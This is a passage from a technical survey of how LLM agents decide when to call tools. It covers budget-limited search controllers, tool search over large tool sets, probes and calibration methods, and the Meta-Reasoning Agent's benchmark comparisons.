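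### Examples, error messages and arithmetic

The researchers also tried adding one or three sample calls for each tool to the prompt. With three samples per tool, Qwen 3 32B and Mistral answered as many questions correctly as before, while Llama's share of correct answers fell from 39 to 28 percent. Failed calls became less common for Qwen (from 34 to 19 percent of questions) and for Llama (from 34 to 20 percent). The samples seem to have helped these two models format calls correctly but not decide which call to make.

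Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports an internal test in which examples helped more, raising accuracy on complicated arguments from 72 to 90 percent. Anthropic recommends realistic examples that show conventions a tool's formal description leaves out, such as how to write a date. The Edinburgh samples used randomly generated arguments, and most of the tools took only one or two simple ones.

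When a call failed, the tool returned a message explaining the mistake. For five of the eight models, accuracy changed little on questions where a call had failed, and Ferguson and colleagues conclude that these models used the messages productively. Llama was more accurate on those questions. This suggests that models can recover from a bad call, but the comparison is between different questions, some of which may have been harder than others.

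In another test, the researchers removed the arithmetic tools and told the models to do the calculations in their own text. Qwen 3 32B's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points. The retrieval tools stayed the same, so the drop mostly reflects weaker base-level work. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less accuracy.

### A low score for a good choice

Ferguson and colleagues infer from the high precision and recall that some of the models reason well at the meta level. But both scores also depend on base-level work.

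If the school question covered five countries, it would have nine essential actions: three lookups, five retrievals and one calculation of the maximum. A model might find the right indicator and the country codes, but use a made-up code for the indicator and stop after all five retrievals fail. Only two of its seven calls would match essential actions, so its precision would be 2/7, or 0.29, and its recall 2/9, or 0.22.

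This model was right to use the retrieval tool, but one mistake made everything that followed wrong. The mistake is partly meta-level, because the model should have looked up the code. The rest is a false belief about what the code is, which is closer to a base-level error. In a question about a single country, an invented country code also makes everything after it wrong.

A second model does everything else correctly but picks out the highest of the five values itself instead of calling the maximum tool. Its recall falls to 0.89, even though it reaches the right answer with one fewer call. The prompt required it to use the tool, so it failed to follow an instruction. But if the model can reliably identify the largest of five numbers, calling the tool has no value as a computation.

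Qwen 3 32B skipped more of the essential actions than Mistral did, yet it answered more questions correctly. It may have done the easy steps itself and used tools for the difficult ones, although the published averages can't confirm this.

A reasonable guess can also lower a model's precision. Some models guessed an indicator's name, asked for its code, and searched only after the guess failed. Searching first takes two calls, while guessing takes one if the guess is right and three if it is wrong, so guessing saves calls on average if it is right more than half the time.

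*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) discusses a standard better suited to such cases, under which an agent should call a tool only when "epistemically necessary", meaning that it can't settle its uncertainty by its own reasoning. An agent can fail this standard by answering without evidence it needs or by calling a tool when it could answer without one. The Edinburgh scores penalize the first failure but count the second as correct if the call is on the list. *SMART* (2025) found both failures. Agents ran code to work out 30 × 40 / 2, while some large models didn't use tools they needed.

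An unnecessary call may also do harm. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on 90 questions, with and without search results. When a model had answered correctly without searching and the results pointed to a different answer, it switched to that answer in 33 to 40 percent of cases. The sample is small, and the uncertainty range for Claude Sonnet 5 is 14 to 55 percent. Still, comparing runs with and without the tool tests whether a call was worth making, which a fixed list of essential actions can't do.

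### Choosing from hundreds of tools

The Edinburgh models were given all 22 tools at once. Agents used by companies often have access to hundreds, and the tool descriptions alone can fill much of the context. In Anthropic's example, the descriptions of 58 tools from five connected services take up about 55,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) before the conversation starts.

Longer lists also lead to worse choices. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model shown every tool in the ToolBench collection chose the right one 92.4 percent of the time when there were 15 tools but 78.2 percent of the time when there were 640. *JTPRO* (2026) measures the choice of tool separately from the choice of arguments, which avoids the problem with invented codes. Increasing the number of tools from 500 to 1,000 mainly made models worse at choosing the tool. When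 they chose the right one, they still usually filled in its arguments correctly.

The usual remedy is to choose in two stages. A search program shortlists tools by comparing their descriptions with the request, and the model picks from the shortlist. This resembles Davis's content-directed invocation, except that the program usually measures similarity between texts instead of inspecting the tools' code. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) described the method as common for large collections of tools. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it is now standard in production harnesses.

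The search program, rather than the model, makes the meta-level decision about which tools to shortlist. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) points out that the usual benchmarks skip this step by giving the model a fixed set of tools. If the search program leaves out the right tool, the model can't choose it, however well it reasons.

In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) distinguish between whether the model was shown the right tool, whether it chose that tool, and whether the call worked. They concentrate on the first question and treat how many tools to show as a stopping problem. A small trained program goes down the ranked list one tool at a time and decides whether to look at another or show the model the tools it has so far.

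The program's reward depends on how impressive its success is compared with chance. If one of *N* tools is right, a random shortlist of *K* tools includes it with probability *K*/*N*. The reward for including the right tool is:

> log₂(*N* / *K*)

With 500 tools, a shortlist that includes the right tool receives a reward of 7.4 if it has 3 tools and 2.3 if it has 100. A shortlist without the right tool receives nothing. The program also loses a little reward for each extra tool it examines.

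On a set of 370 tools, this program's shortlists averaged about 7 tools and included the right one 90.3 percent of the time. Always showing 50 tools raised that only to 90.8 percent. But when Repantis and colleagues used a better method to rank the tools, the program became overconfident. It stopped after 1.4 tools on average and included the right one 85 percent of the time, whereas always showing the top five would have included it 97.5 percent of the time.

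Shorter lists helped the model choose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1 percent of the time from the adaptive shortlists and 87.1 percent when it always saw five tools.

Anthropic and OpenAI now also let the model search for tools. The model starts with a search tool and perhaps a few others, and loads more tool descriptions as it needs them. It makes two meta-level decisions, what kind of tool to look for and which of the results to use, and it can search again if the first results are poor. According to Anthropic's documentation, models select tools less accurately when more than 30 to 50 are loaded, and tool search is on by default.

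In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool collections, tool search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49 to 74 percent and that of the newer Opus 4.5 from 79.5 to 88.1 percent. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* presents tool search mainly as a way to save tokens and time. VentureBeat reports that in OpenAI's test on 250 tasks, GPT-5.4 used 47 percent fewer tokens with tool search and had the same accuracy as with every tool in its context. These are the companies' own figures on different tasks, but they suggest that newer models handle long tool lists better, so the main benefit of tool search is increasingly saving tokens rather than preventing mistakes.

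### Fewer choices during the run

Models can now also write a script that makes many calls. In Anthropic's example, an agent must find which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budgets. In the ordinary loop, it requests each person's expenses separately and receives more than 2,000 items. With a script, the code retrieves all the expenses and compares them with the budgets, and the agent receives only the names of those who overspent. On complex research tasks, scripts reduced average token use by 37 percent.

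A script could similarly retrieve every country's enrolment and return the highest. The model would make most of its meta-level decisions before seeing any of the values, as in the compiled control that Genesereth wanted for MRS. The script would need fewer model calls, but an obviously wrong figure would go unnoticed unless the model had written a check for it.

In *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools*, Abuzakuk, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026) fix some choices before the agent receives a task. They search records of earlier runs for tool calls that often follow one another, then combine each such sequence into a single tool, which they call a "meta-tool". Despite its name, a meta-tool is a fixed series of base-level steps, and it spares the agent some meta-level decisions. The method reduced model calls by up to 11.9 percent and raised the success rate by up to 4.2 percentage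 points. It works only if future tasks resemble the recorded ones.

### Is a tool call a computation or an action?

Whether a tool call counts as a computation in Russell and Wefald's scheme depends on what the call does. Wang and colleagues sort tools into three groups: computation, perception (gathering information from the environment) and action (changing it).

A calculator call fits the scheme without adjustment. Its result depends only on its inputs, and it changes nothing except what the agent knows.

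With a small adjustment, the formula for the value of a computation applies to a web search much as it did to looking into closed boxes. The agent has to estimate both what the source might report and how likely it is to be right. The models that gave up correct answers after a search seem to have trusted the results too much, which is rarely a problem with a calculator.

Sending an email doesn't fit the formula, which assumes that the agent's options stay the same while it thinks, apart from the loss of time. An email can change those options, and it can do good or harm even if the agent learns nothing from it.

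Abuzakuk and colleagues give the example of a company agent that receives the request "Send a copy of Alice's passport to HR". The agent looks up Alice's employee record, retrieves the passport, finds HR's address and sends the email. If it picks the wrong Alice at first, it can search again, but it can't undo sending the passport. The first three calls gather information for the fourth. Choosing to send the email is therefore ordinary action selection, in the middle layer of Cox and Raja's model, while choosing to look up the address is a decision about how to think.

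*Generative to Agentic AI* (2025) draws the distinction differently and treats tools as parts of the agent, partly because using one often takes only a single call. That reasoning works for a calculator, but a single call can also delete a file. The distinction has to depend on what each call changes, not on the tool's name, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the same database tool can calculate a square root, read a table or add a row to it.

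The data and arithmetic tools in the Edinburgh experiment only calculate or read stored files. Choosing among them is meta-level reasoning in the classical sense, with the small adjustment for gathering information. A high score on the test is much weaker evidence about an agent that can send emails or delete files, because mistakes in the test had no consequences outside it.

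## Whether a tool call is worth its cost: search agents with a budget

The Edinburgh test examined which tools a model called, but the calls were free. In practice, every search takes time and money, so a developer may limit how many an agent can run. The agent then has to decide whether another search is worth using part of its remaining budget.

*Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that makes this decision for agents that answer questions by searching. One of the questions is how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, a hockey team, played their home games. The agent has to identify the arena before it can look up the capacity.

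Each question comes with two limits, one on tool calls and one on the tokens the agent writes. Fang and colleagues tested four budgets: one call and 100 tokens, two calls and 200 tokens, two calls and 300 tokens, and three calls and 500 tokens. An agent that exceeds either limit fails the question, even if its answer is right. Text the agent reads, such as search results, doesn't count toward the limits, although a developer would normally pay for it too.

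### Scoring the next step

Before each step, the controller chooses among three actions:

- **Search** for more evidence.
- **Decompose** the question, which means searching for a missing link, such as the name of the arena. This also uses a tool call.
- **Answer** from the evidence collected so far.

The controller is an ordinary program with fixed rules, separate from the language model. It has the question, the evidence, any candidate answer and the remaining budget, but it can't know what a search will return. For each action it calculates:

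> utility = progress + structure − budget penalty
>
> score = utility / cost, or zero if the utility is negative

Progress is an estimate of how much the action would help. It comes from a critic, which is the same language model prompted to rate the agent's partial work. Structure adds or subtracts points for features of the situation. For example, a missing link favors decomposing, and weak evidence counts against answering. Cost reflects how much of the budget the action is likely to use.

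The budget penalty makes searching and decomposing less attractive as the budget runs low, and it can become a bonus for answering. It depends on whichever limit is closer:

> pressure = 1 − the smaller of (calls left / calls allowed) and (tokens left / tokens allowed)

A few rules, called guards, can then block an action or lower its score. The controller picks the action with the highest remaining score and inserts a matching instruction into the model's prompt. The model writes the query or the answer, but it doesn't choose between searching and answering.

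Suppose the agent has three calls and 500 tokens for the arena question. Its first search used 150 tokens and found the name of the arena but not the capacity. Two thirds of the calls and 70 percent of the tokens remain, so the pressure is one third. Fang and colleagues don't publish the scores behind any single decision, so the numbers in this table are invented:

| Action | Progress | Structure | Budget penalty | Utility | Cost | Score |
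|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Decompose | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Answer | 0.20 | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Answering scores highest because it uses so little of the budget, even though the agent would have to guess the capacity. A guard blocks the answer for lack of evidence, and the agent searches again.

Suppose the second search finds the capacity and uses another 150 tokens. Only one call remains, and the pressure rises to two thirds. A third search might now have a progress of 0.15 and a penalty of 0.30. Its utility would then be negative and its score zero, so the agent would answer with one call unused.

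### How the score differs from the value of a computation

Fang and colleagues call their score "value of information" but describe it as an "operational estimate of marginal task value per unit budget". It differs in several ways from Russell and Wefald's value of a computation, which is the expected improvement in the agent's choice minus the cost.

Unlike MGSS*, the controller doesn't check whether each possible result would change the agent's choice. It can therefore give a high score to a search that couldn't change the choice, as long as the critic predicts progress or some evidence is missing.

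The controller also divides the benefit by the cost instead of subtracting the cost, which can reverse the ranking of two actions. An action with a benefit of 0.4 and a cost of 0.1 has a net value of 0.3 and a ratio of 4. One with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1 has a higher net value, 1, but a lower ratio, 2. Ratios make some sense under a fixed limit, because unused calls have no value and the only drawback of a search is what it prevents the agent from doing later. But always picking the best ratio can waste part of a budget, as in the earlier example of an agent with 10 seconds for three tasks.

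Fang and colleagues also set the main coefficients by hand, including 0.14 for the decomposition bonus and 0.18 for the early-answer penalty. They used the same values for every model and benchmark rather than tuning the controller to each test, but the values may not reflect real gains and costs.

The paper proves that the utility stays close to the value an ideal one-step lookahead would calculate, provided that the errors in the utility's parts are small. The proof takes the size of those errors as given. Extending it to the guards also requires assuming that they never rank a worse action above the best one.

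### Committing to an answer

When the search ends, a second set of rules compares the agent's answer with a refined version built from the same evidence. The rules keep the original unless the change is low-risk, such as correcting a "yes" to a "no" or completing a name. They also keep it if the agent had to break the question down, because the remaining error may be in the reasoning. This stage uses no further searches or model calls.

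The aim is to change an answer only if the likely gain outweighs the risk of spoiling a correct one. For the arena question, the rules changed "3,677" to "3,677 seated". This can raise the score on a benchmark that checks wording against a reference answer, but it gives the user no new information.

### Results against other search agents

Fang and colleagues used four sets of questions that require several facts: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. They compared their controller with four other systems:

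- **BAVT** explores a tree of possible next steps and takes the remaining budget into account. The new controller runs on top of its search procedure.
- **BATS** keeps track of the budget inside the agent's loop.
- **AFlow** works out a sequence of steps before the agent receives any questions.
- **Search-o1** lets a reasoning model search while it thinks.

The table gives F1, which measures the overlap in words between an answer and the reference, from 0 to 1. Each figure is the average over the four benchmarks, calculated from the published results for the model Qwen3-32B:

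| Budget | New controller | BAVT | BATS | AFlow | Search-o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 call, 100 tokens | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 2 calls, 200 tokens | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 2 calls, 300 tokens | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 3 calls, 500 tokens | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

BATS improves from 0.06 to 0.53 when it gets 100 more tokens and no more calls, probably because most of its runs had exceeded the smaller limit and failed automatically. At the two larger budgets it does about as well as the new controller, so the controller's advantage over BATS comes more from staying within tight limits than from finding better evidence.

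BAVT is the fairest comparison because it uses the same search procedure as the new controller. Across three models, four benchmarks and four budgets, the new controller's F1 was on average 0.053 higher than BAVT's, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.042 to 0.064. The results were more mixed with Qwen3.5-122B, where BATS or BAVT led in several cases at higher budgets.

With Qwen3-32B and the budget of two calls and 300 tokens, the controller was also faster, averaging 15.2 seconds per question compared with 20.9 for BAVT.

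In the same setting, Fang and colleagues removed parts of the score one at a time. The full controller averaged 0.52. Removing the budget penalty lowered the average to 0.38, and removing the division by cost, the structural signals or the guards lowered it to between 0.40 and 0.41. BAVT alone scored 0.41, so removing any one part eliminated the improvement over BAVT. The method seems to depend on the balance among its parts, which may be hard to preserve if someone adds a new action or tool. Small differences deserve some caution because the published tables don't fully agree. The full controller's F1 on Bamboogle at this budget is 0.56 in one table and 0.53 in another.

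### What tools cost when they work

Fang and colleagues limit the number of calls and tokens, but using a tool can also make the answer worse. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) call this loss the "tool-use tax". They gave three models a calculator and grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, and added irrelevant text on the same topic to most of the problems.

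To find where the loss arises, they introduced tool use in stages. Qwen3-32B's results were:

| Setup | Correct answers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasons in its own text | 91.4% | |
| The prompt switches to a tool-calling format, without tools | 78.6% | −12.8 |
| The model calls tools but gets placeholder results | 50.9% | −27.6 |
| The tools return real results | 75.8% | +24.8 |

The calculator's results helped, but the model still did 15.6 percentage points worse than without tools. GPT-4.1-mini lost 14.1 points and Qwen3-4B lost 33.4.

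The placeholder results may have misled the model, so the drop of 27.6 points probably overstates how much calling a tool hurts performance by itself. The overall loss doesn't depend on that stage. Qwen3-32B also did 16.4 points worse with tools on the basic version of the problems, so the irrelevant text doesn't explain the loss.

The calculator was also largely redundant. Zhang and colleagues looked at the problems that Qwen3-32B solved with real results but not with placeholders, and found that it could solve 94 percent of them without any tools.

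The agent's most common failure was making too few successful calculations before it answered, so calling the calculator less often would not fix it. Zhang and colleagues trained a small program to detect such cases and require another step, which raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.6 to 69.1 percent. Once an agent relies on a tool, stopping too soon can be as harmful as making an unnecessary call.

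The loss also varies with the task. On HotpotQA, where the tools searched and read passages, it was only 0.6 to 2.5 points. Other studies find similar variation:

- *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) finds that agents working with images make most of their tool calls on items that a reference system without tools already answers correctly.
- *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) adds tools to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The tools helped a reasoning model and hurt a non-reasoning one.
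- In *TIDE-Bench* (2026), tools improved results most on SimpleQA, at moderate cost. HotpotQA required the most extra tokens for a fairly small gain.
- *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that models with 30 billion parameters often used fewer tokens with tools, because running code replaced long calculations in text. Some models with 4 billion parameters used up to about 35 percent more.

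The value of a call therefore depends on what the particular model can do without it. Fang and colleagues' controller uses the same coefficients for every model, so it can account for this only through the critic's ratings.

### Reading the model's internal state

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, look for signs of what the model can do in its internal activity. Their method, MeCo, has three steps:

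1. The model answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a query needs a tool, and adds a short explanation.
2. A probe, which is a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activity, gives a score to the activity at that first word. A high score suggests that the model has judged its own abilities correctly.
3. A program compares the score with two thresholds, chosen from earlier examples, and uses the result to refine the decision.

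Li and colleagues fitted the probe by comparing the model's activity under pairs of contrasting prompts. They did not have to retrain the model.

On 1,040 test queries, Llama 3 8B's own answer about whether it needed a tool was right 58.3 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent for decisions made with MeCo. The model's internal activity therefore seems to contain information about its limits that its stated answer doesn't reflect.

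Part of the improvement may come from correcting a tendency to output "Yes" or "No" too often. When Li and colleagues changed only the probability required to accept "Yes", Llama's score rose to 62.7 percent. Mistral 7B's rose from 68.5 to 73.1 percent, close to MeCo's 74.7.

MeCo helped even less once the model had been trained to make the decision itself. After Li and colleagues trained Llama on 4,000 examples of tool decisions, its own decisions were right 80.8 percent of the time, and MeCo raised this to 82.3 percent. They measured only whether each decision was right, not whether the final answers improved or what the calls cost. Developers also can't use the probe on a proprietary model whose internal activity is hidden.

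### Giving the model probabilities

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, estimate the relevant probabilities, write them into the prompt and leave the decision to the model. In one test, the model may search once before it answers a factual question. A correct answer earns 1 point without a search and *γ* points after one, where *γ* is less than 1. The model should search when:

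> *γ* × P(correct after searching) ≥ P(correct without searching)

Suppose the model has a 30 percent chance of being right without searching and a 60 percent chance after searching. If *γ* is 0.6, searching earns 0.36 points on average and answering immediately earns 0.30, so the model should search. If *γ* is 0.4, searching earns only 0.24, so the model should answer immediately. This comparison is much closer to the value of a computation than Fang and colleagues' score is, except that searching multiplies the reward by *γ* instead of subtracting a separate amount.

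Ding and colleagues use one average for all questions as the chance of being right after a search. For the chance without a search, they use the model's stated confidence, corrected using earlier questions. The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029. This small gap doesn't prove that the model's confidence is higher on the questions it answers correctly. The model, Qwen3-8B, answered 22.6 percent of the test questions correctly without searching, so an estimate of 23 percent for every question would also have had a small gap.

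Ding and colleagues first checked whether the model could use such probabilities. They used a puzzle in which one of three boxes holds a prize and looking in a box reduces the eventual reward. When Qwen3-8B had the probabilities and could reason at length, it followed the best policy in 94 percent of cases. With the probabilities but no chance to reason, it did so in 20 percent. Without the probabilities, the figure was 23 percent, but the best policy depends on knowing them.

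The benefit was much smaller on 1,000 real questions, for which the probabilities were only estimates:

| Method | Questions searched | Correct answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model decides, with probabilities | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Without the probabilities, the model sometimes commented on how well it knew the subject or on the cost of searching, but it didn't consistently act on these comments. It tended to answer if it came up with a plausible answer and to search otherwise. As with MeCo, the model had some relevant knowledge about itself but didn't reliably use it.

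In another test, an agent had to read a data file of unknown format. It could check the format first or run its code and see whether it worked. Ding and colleagues trained one agent with rewards that took the costs into account, but it checked first every time, even when the cost of checking was relatively high. A second agent, which also received estimates of the likely format, adjusted its approach to the costs. Its average reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the first.

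### Training with a price on reasoning

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, had earlier trained models to decide how much to reason, without giving them tools or any estimates at run time. They based their reward on Russell and Wefald's value of a computation. A piece of reasoning earns:

> log P(correct answer, given the question and the reasoning)
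> − log P(correct answer, given the question alone)
> − price × number of tokens

Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 before reasoning, and each token carries a penalty of 0.01. Sixty tokens of reasoning that raise the probability to 0.8 receive a reward of 1.39 − 0.60 = 0.79. A hundred tokens that raise it to 0.9 receive only 1.50 − 1.00 = 0.50, so training favors the shorter reasoning.

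The model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each training question. De Sabbata and colleagues kept those with above-average rewards, trained the model on them and repeated the process for five rounds.

They compared the method with STaR, a similar training procedure that rewards correct answers but ignores length. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 146 tokens and 63.5 percent accuracy with the method, compared with 215 tokens and 61.9 percent with STaR. Across two Llama models, the method used 23 to 32 percent fewer tokens than STaR, and 35 to 42 percent fewer than the untrained models prompted to reason step by step. The trained models also wrote less on easy questions than on hard ones, so they hadn't simply learned to be brief.

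Nobody can calculate the reward for a new question, because doing so requires the correct answer. The deployed model makes the decision by habit, without extra computation, but the habit reflects how heavily tokens were penalized during training. If a user is suddenly in a hurry, the model cannot give tokens more weight, whereas Fang and colleagues' controller checks the remaining budget before every step.

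### Should the controller be Bayesian?

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the program directing an agent should make decisions consistent with Bayesian reasoning. The language model can stay as it is. A separate controller would keep probabilities for the facts that matter to the task, update them after every result, and call a tool only if the expected improvement outweighs the cost.

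One of their examples is a system that writes code, in which the controller tracks the probability that the code will pass all its tests. Suppose this starts at 60 percent. A reviewing model approves 90 percent of good code and 40 percent of faulty code, and it approves this code. The probability that the code is good rises to:

> (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 77 percent

Suppose releasing faulty code loses 20 points and running the tests loses 1 point. The tests are worth running whenever the chance of a fault is above 5 percent. The chance is still 23 percent, so the controller runs them.

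Papamarkou and colleagues give two main reasons for keeping these probabilities outside the language model. A model's next-word probabilities don't measure its uncertainty about the task, since they may be spread over several ways of phrasing the same answer. Language models also often fail to update their predictions as Bayesian reasoning requires. With an explicit controller, a developer can change the penalty for a mistake, and the controller's decisions will change accordingly.

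But the controller needs to know how reliable each source is and whether the sources are independent. If the reviewing model approves the same code four times and the controller counts these as four independent opinions, its estimate of the chance of a fault falls to 2.5 percent. The controller would then skip the tests, although the repeated approvals may have added almost no information. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest giving related evidence less weight, or asking a person when the conclusion is fragile. They offer their examples as starting points, not complete algorithms.

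Papamarkou and colleagues also acknowledge a practical objection to their position. Developers already direct agents with prompts and simple workflows, and there is little evidence that the lack of explicit probabilities holds these agents back, especially on short tasks where mistakes are easy to correct. Other methods, such as reinforcement learning, can handle uncertainty without tracking it explicitly. They respond that such methods become less adequate as tasks get longer and the stakes rise.

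Ding and colleagues' results support part of each view. Their trained agent adapted to costs only when it received explicit estimates, as Papamarkou and colleagues would expect. But the language model could apply those estimates itself, without a separate Bayesian controller. For a single search, the rule is one comparison that ordinary software could make without error, so the harder problem is getting good probabilities, which a Bayesian controller would also need. The model followed the best policy almost perfectly when it had exact probabilities, but estimated ones raised its reward by only about 3.5 percent on real questions.

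Fang and colleagues' controller improved on BAVT without tracking probabilities, which favors the practical view, but they didn't compare it with a Bayesian controller. Their agents also made at most three tool calls, and Ding and colleagues' question-answering agent made at most one search. Papamarkou and colleagues' case, however, rests mainly on longer runs, where tracking what it has learned could help a controller more, but the controller also has more chances to count the same evidence twice.

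## A separate controller for long runs: the Meta-Reasoning Agent

An agent that makes three tool calls has little history to keep track of, but one that rebuilds a computer program may make more than a thousand model calls. In a loop like ReAct, the model's context fills up with failed attempts, partial results and comments on them. The agent has to work out which of these to trust, which to build on and when to stop.

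In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) take these decisions out of the working history. Their Meta-Reasoning Agent, developed at Meta Superintelligence Labs, is a harness in which a controller decides what work to do next and separate workers do it. Both run on the same language model, with no special training for either role. A worker is a single model call on most tasks, but on programming tasks it is a coding agent that runs commands and edits files over many calls.

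### One cycle of control

The harness stores every worker's output in a memory, with an identifier and a title, and the controller can add its own notes. The controller carries only a short account of the run, called the state, from one cycle to the next, and rewrites it each time.

Dahal and colleagues use the example of a proof whose main argument looks sound but depends on a lemma, an intermediate result, that nobody has verified. The agent could work on the lemma, have a worker check the whole argument, or abandon the approach. The controller decides in four stages:

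1. **Assess.** It reads the latest attempts and judges each one as likely correct, incomplete or fundamentally flawed. It then updates the state, which now records that the main argument is promising and the lemma is unverified.
2. **Propose.** It lists things the agent could do next, such as proving the lemma, looking for a counterexample to it, trying a different approach, or submitting the proof as it stands.
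3. **Evaluate.** It rates each option as high, medium or low value, given the remaining budget, and decides how many workers to assign. If the whole proof depends on the lemma, checking it may be worth more than starting another proof.
4. **Dispatch.** It writes the instruction to check the lemma, attaches the proof and any useful critiques, and starts the workers.

If the check finds a flaw, the controller may favor a different approach in the next cycle. When it decides to stop on a text task such as this one, it has to submit word for word an output already in memory, so even a small correction to the final proof requires another worker.

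### What the controller and the workers see

Each stage starts with an empty context. It receives the task and an index of the memory, along with the following:

| Stage | What else it receives |
|---|---|
| Assess | The previous state and the full text of the new outputs |
| Propose | The new state |
| Evaluate | The new state, the list of options and the budget |
| Dispatch | The recommendation from the evaluate stage |

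The index contains only identifiers and titles. One sample entry is a controller's note that a proof is missing its base case, and the next is a worker's repair of that proof. Any stage can retrieve an entry's full text, but it must first identify the entry as relevant from the title or the state.

A worker receives even less information, only the task, its instruction and any outputs the controller chose to attach. The controller may attach none if it is requesting a fresh attempt. The worker never receives the state or the controller's reasoning, so the instruction has to make sense by itself. Dahal and colleagues tell the dispatch stage not to send only a shorthand label such as "merge_cli_quirks", because the worker would lack the context to interpret it.

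The propose stage doesn't receive the remaining budget, so that it will list valuable options even if they would use many calls. Suppose only 20 calls remain, and a completely different proof would avoid the lemma but would probably need eight workers. The propose stage might omit this proof if it received the budget. If the proof is listed, the evaluate stage can reject it or try it with one or two workers. This is a sensible reason, but Dahal and colleagues didn't test whether hiding the budget improves the options.

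The evaluate stage weighs expected gain and cost, as Russell and Wefald's value of a computation does, but through what Dahal and colleagues call "a prompted, qualitative assessment". It doesn't estimate the chance that checking the lemma will change which proof the agent submits.

### The cost of deliberation

Each cycle takes at least four model calls before any worker starts, and more if a stage retrieves something from memory. The harness charges these calls to the same budget as the workers' calls:

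> budget left = previous budget − controller calls − worker calls

Suppose each cycle starts three workers on a text task. The cycle then takes seven calls, so a budget of 100 calls allows 14 cycles and 42 worker outputs. An agent that made each decision in one call could run 25 rounds on the same budget and get 75 outputs. With a budget of 25 calls, the Meta-Reasoning Agent would get 9 outputs and the other agent 18. The Meta-Reasoning Agent therefore has to choose its work much better to make up for getting fewer outputs. Van Harmelen measured the same kind of overhead in rule interpreters.

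Some evaluations don't count the controller's work. *Beyond Memory* (2026) includes tests of LongHorizon-Harness, in which a manager assigns tasks, an executor carries them out and an auditor checks the results. Only operations on the environment count toward the budget in these tests. Model calls inside the three roles are treated as overhead, which can make deliberation appear to require no computation.

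### The Direct Control Agent

To test whether the extra deliberation helps, Dahal and colleagues built a second system, the Direct Control Agent. It has the same budget, can start the same workers with the same worker prompt, and can choose which earlier outputs each worker sees. But it runs as one long conversation, and the model chooses each action in a single call with the full history in its context. It has no separate memory to search because every output is already in the conversation.

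They compared the two agents on four benchmarks, using three models:

- **IMO ProofBench-Advanced** has 30 difficult mathematical proofs and gives partial credit.
- **ARC-AGI-2** has 120 puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples of colored grids.
- **LongCoT-mini** has 507 problems in logic, computer science, chemistry, chess and mathematics that need many steps, each manageable by itself.
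- **ProgramBench** has 200 programs to rebuild. The agent can run the original program and read its documentation, but it can't see the source code.

The budget was 100 model calls per problem on the first three benchmarks and 1,200 on ProgramBench. In the table, the first score is for direct control and the second is for the Meta-Reasoning Agent:

| Model | Proofs | ARC-AGI-2 | LongCoT-mini | ProgramBench |
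|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 → 91.3 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 53.5 → 62.7 | 46.9 → 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 63.7 → 71.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.0 → 80.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 | 65.3 → 66.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The Meta-Reasoning Agent scored higher in all 12 comparisons, though several of the gains are small. It solved about two more problems out of 507 with GPT-5.5 on LongCoT-mini, and three more puzzles out of 120 with Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-2. The consistency is better evidence than any single gain. If the two agents were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the Meta-Reasoning Agent would win all 12 about once in 4,000 tries. The comparisons share models and problems, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests.

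A ProgramBench score of 71.5 percent means that the rebuilt programs pass an average of 71.5 percent of the hidden tests, not that 71.5 percent of the programs work. In *ProgramBench* (2026), Yang, Lieret and colleagues, who created the benchmark, mainly count programs that pass every test, and none of the nine models they tried produced one. They consider the share of tests passed useful only for comparing systems, because a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw.

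### Comparisons with other agents

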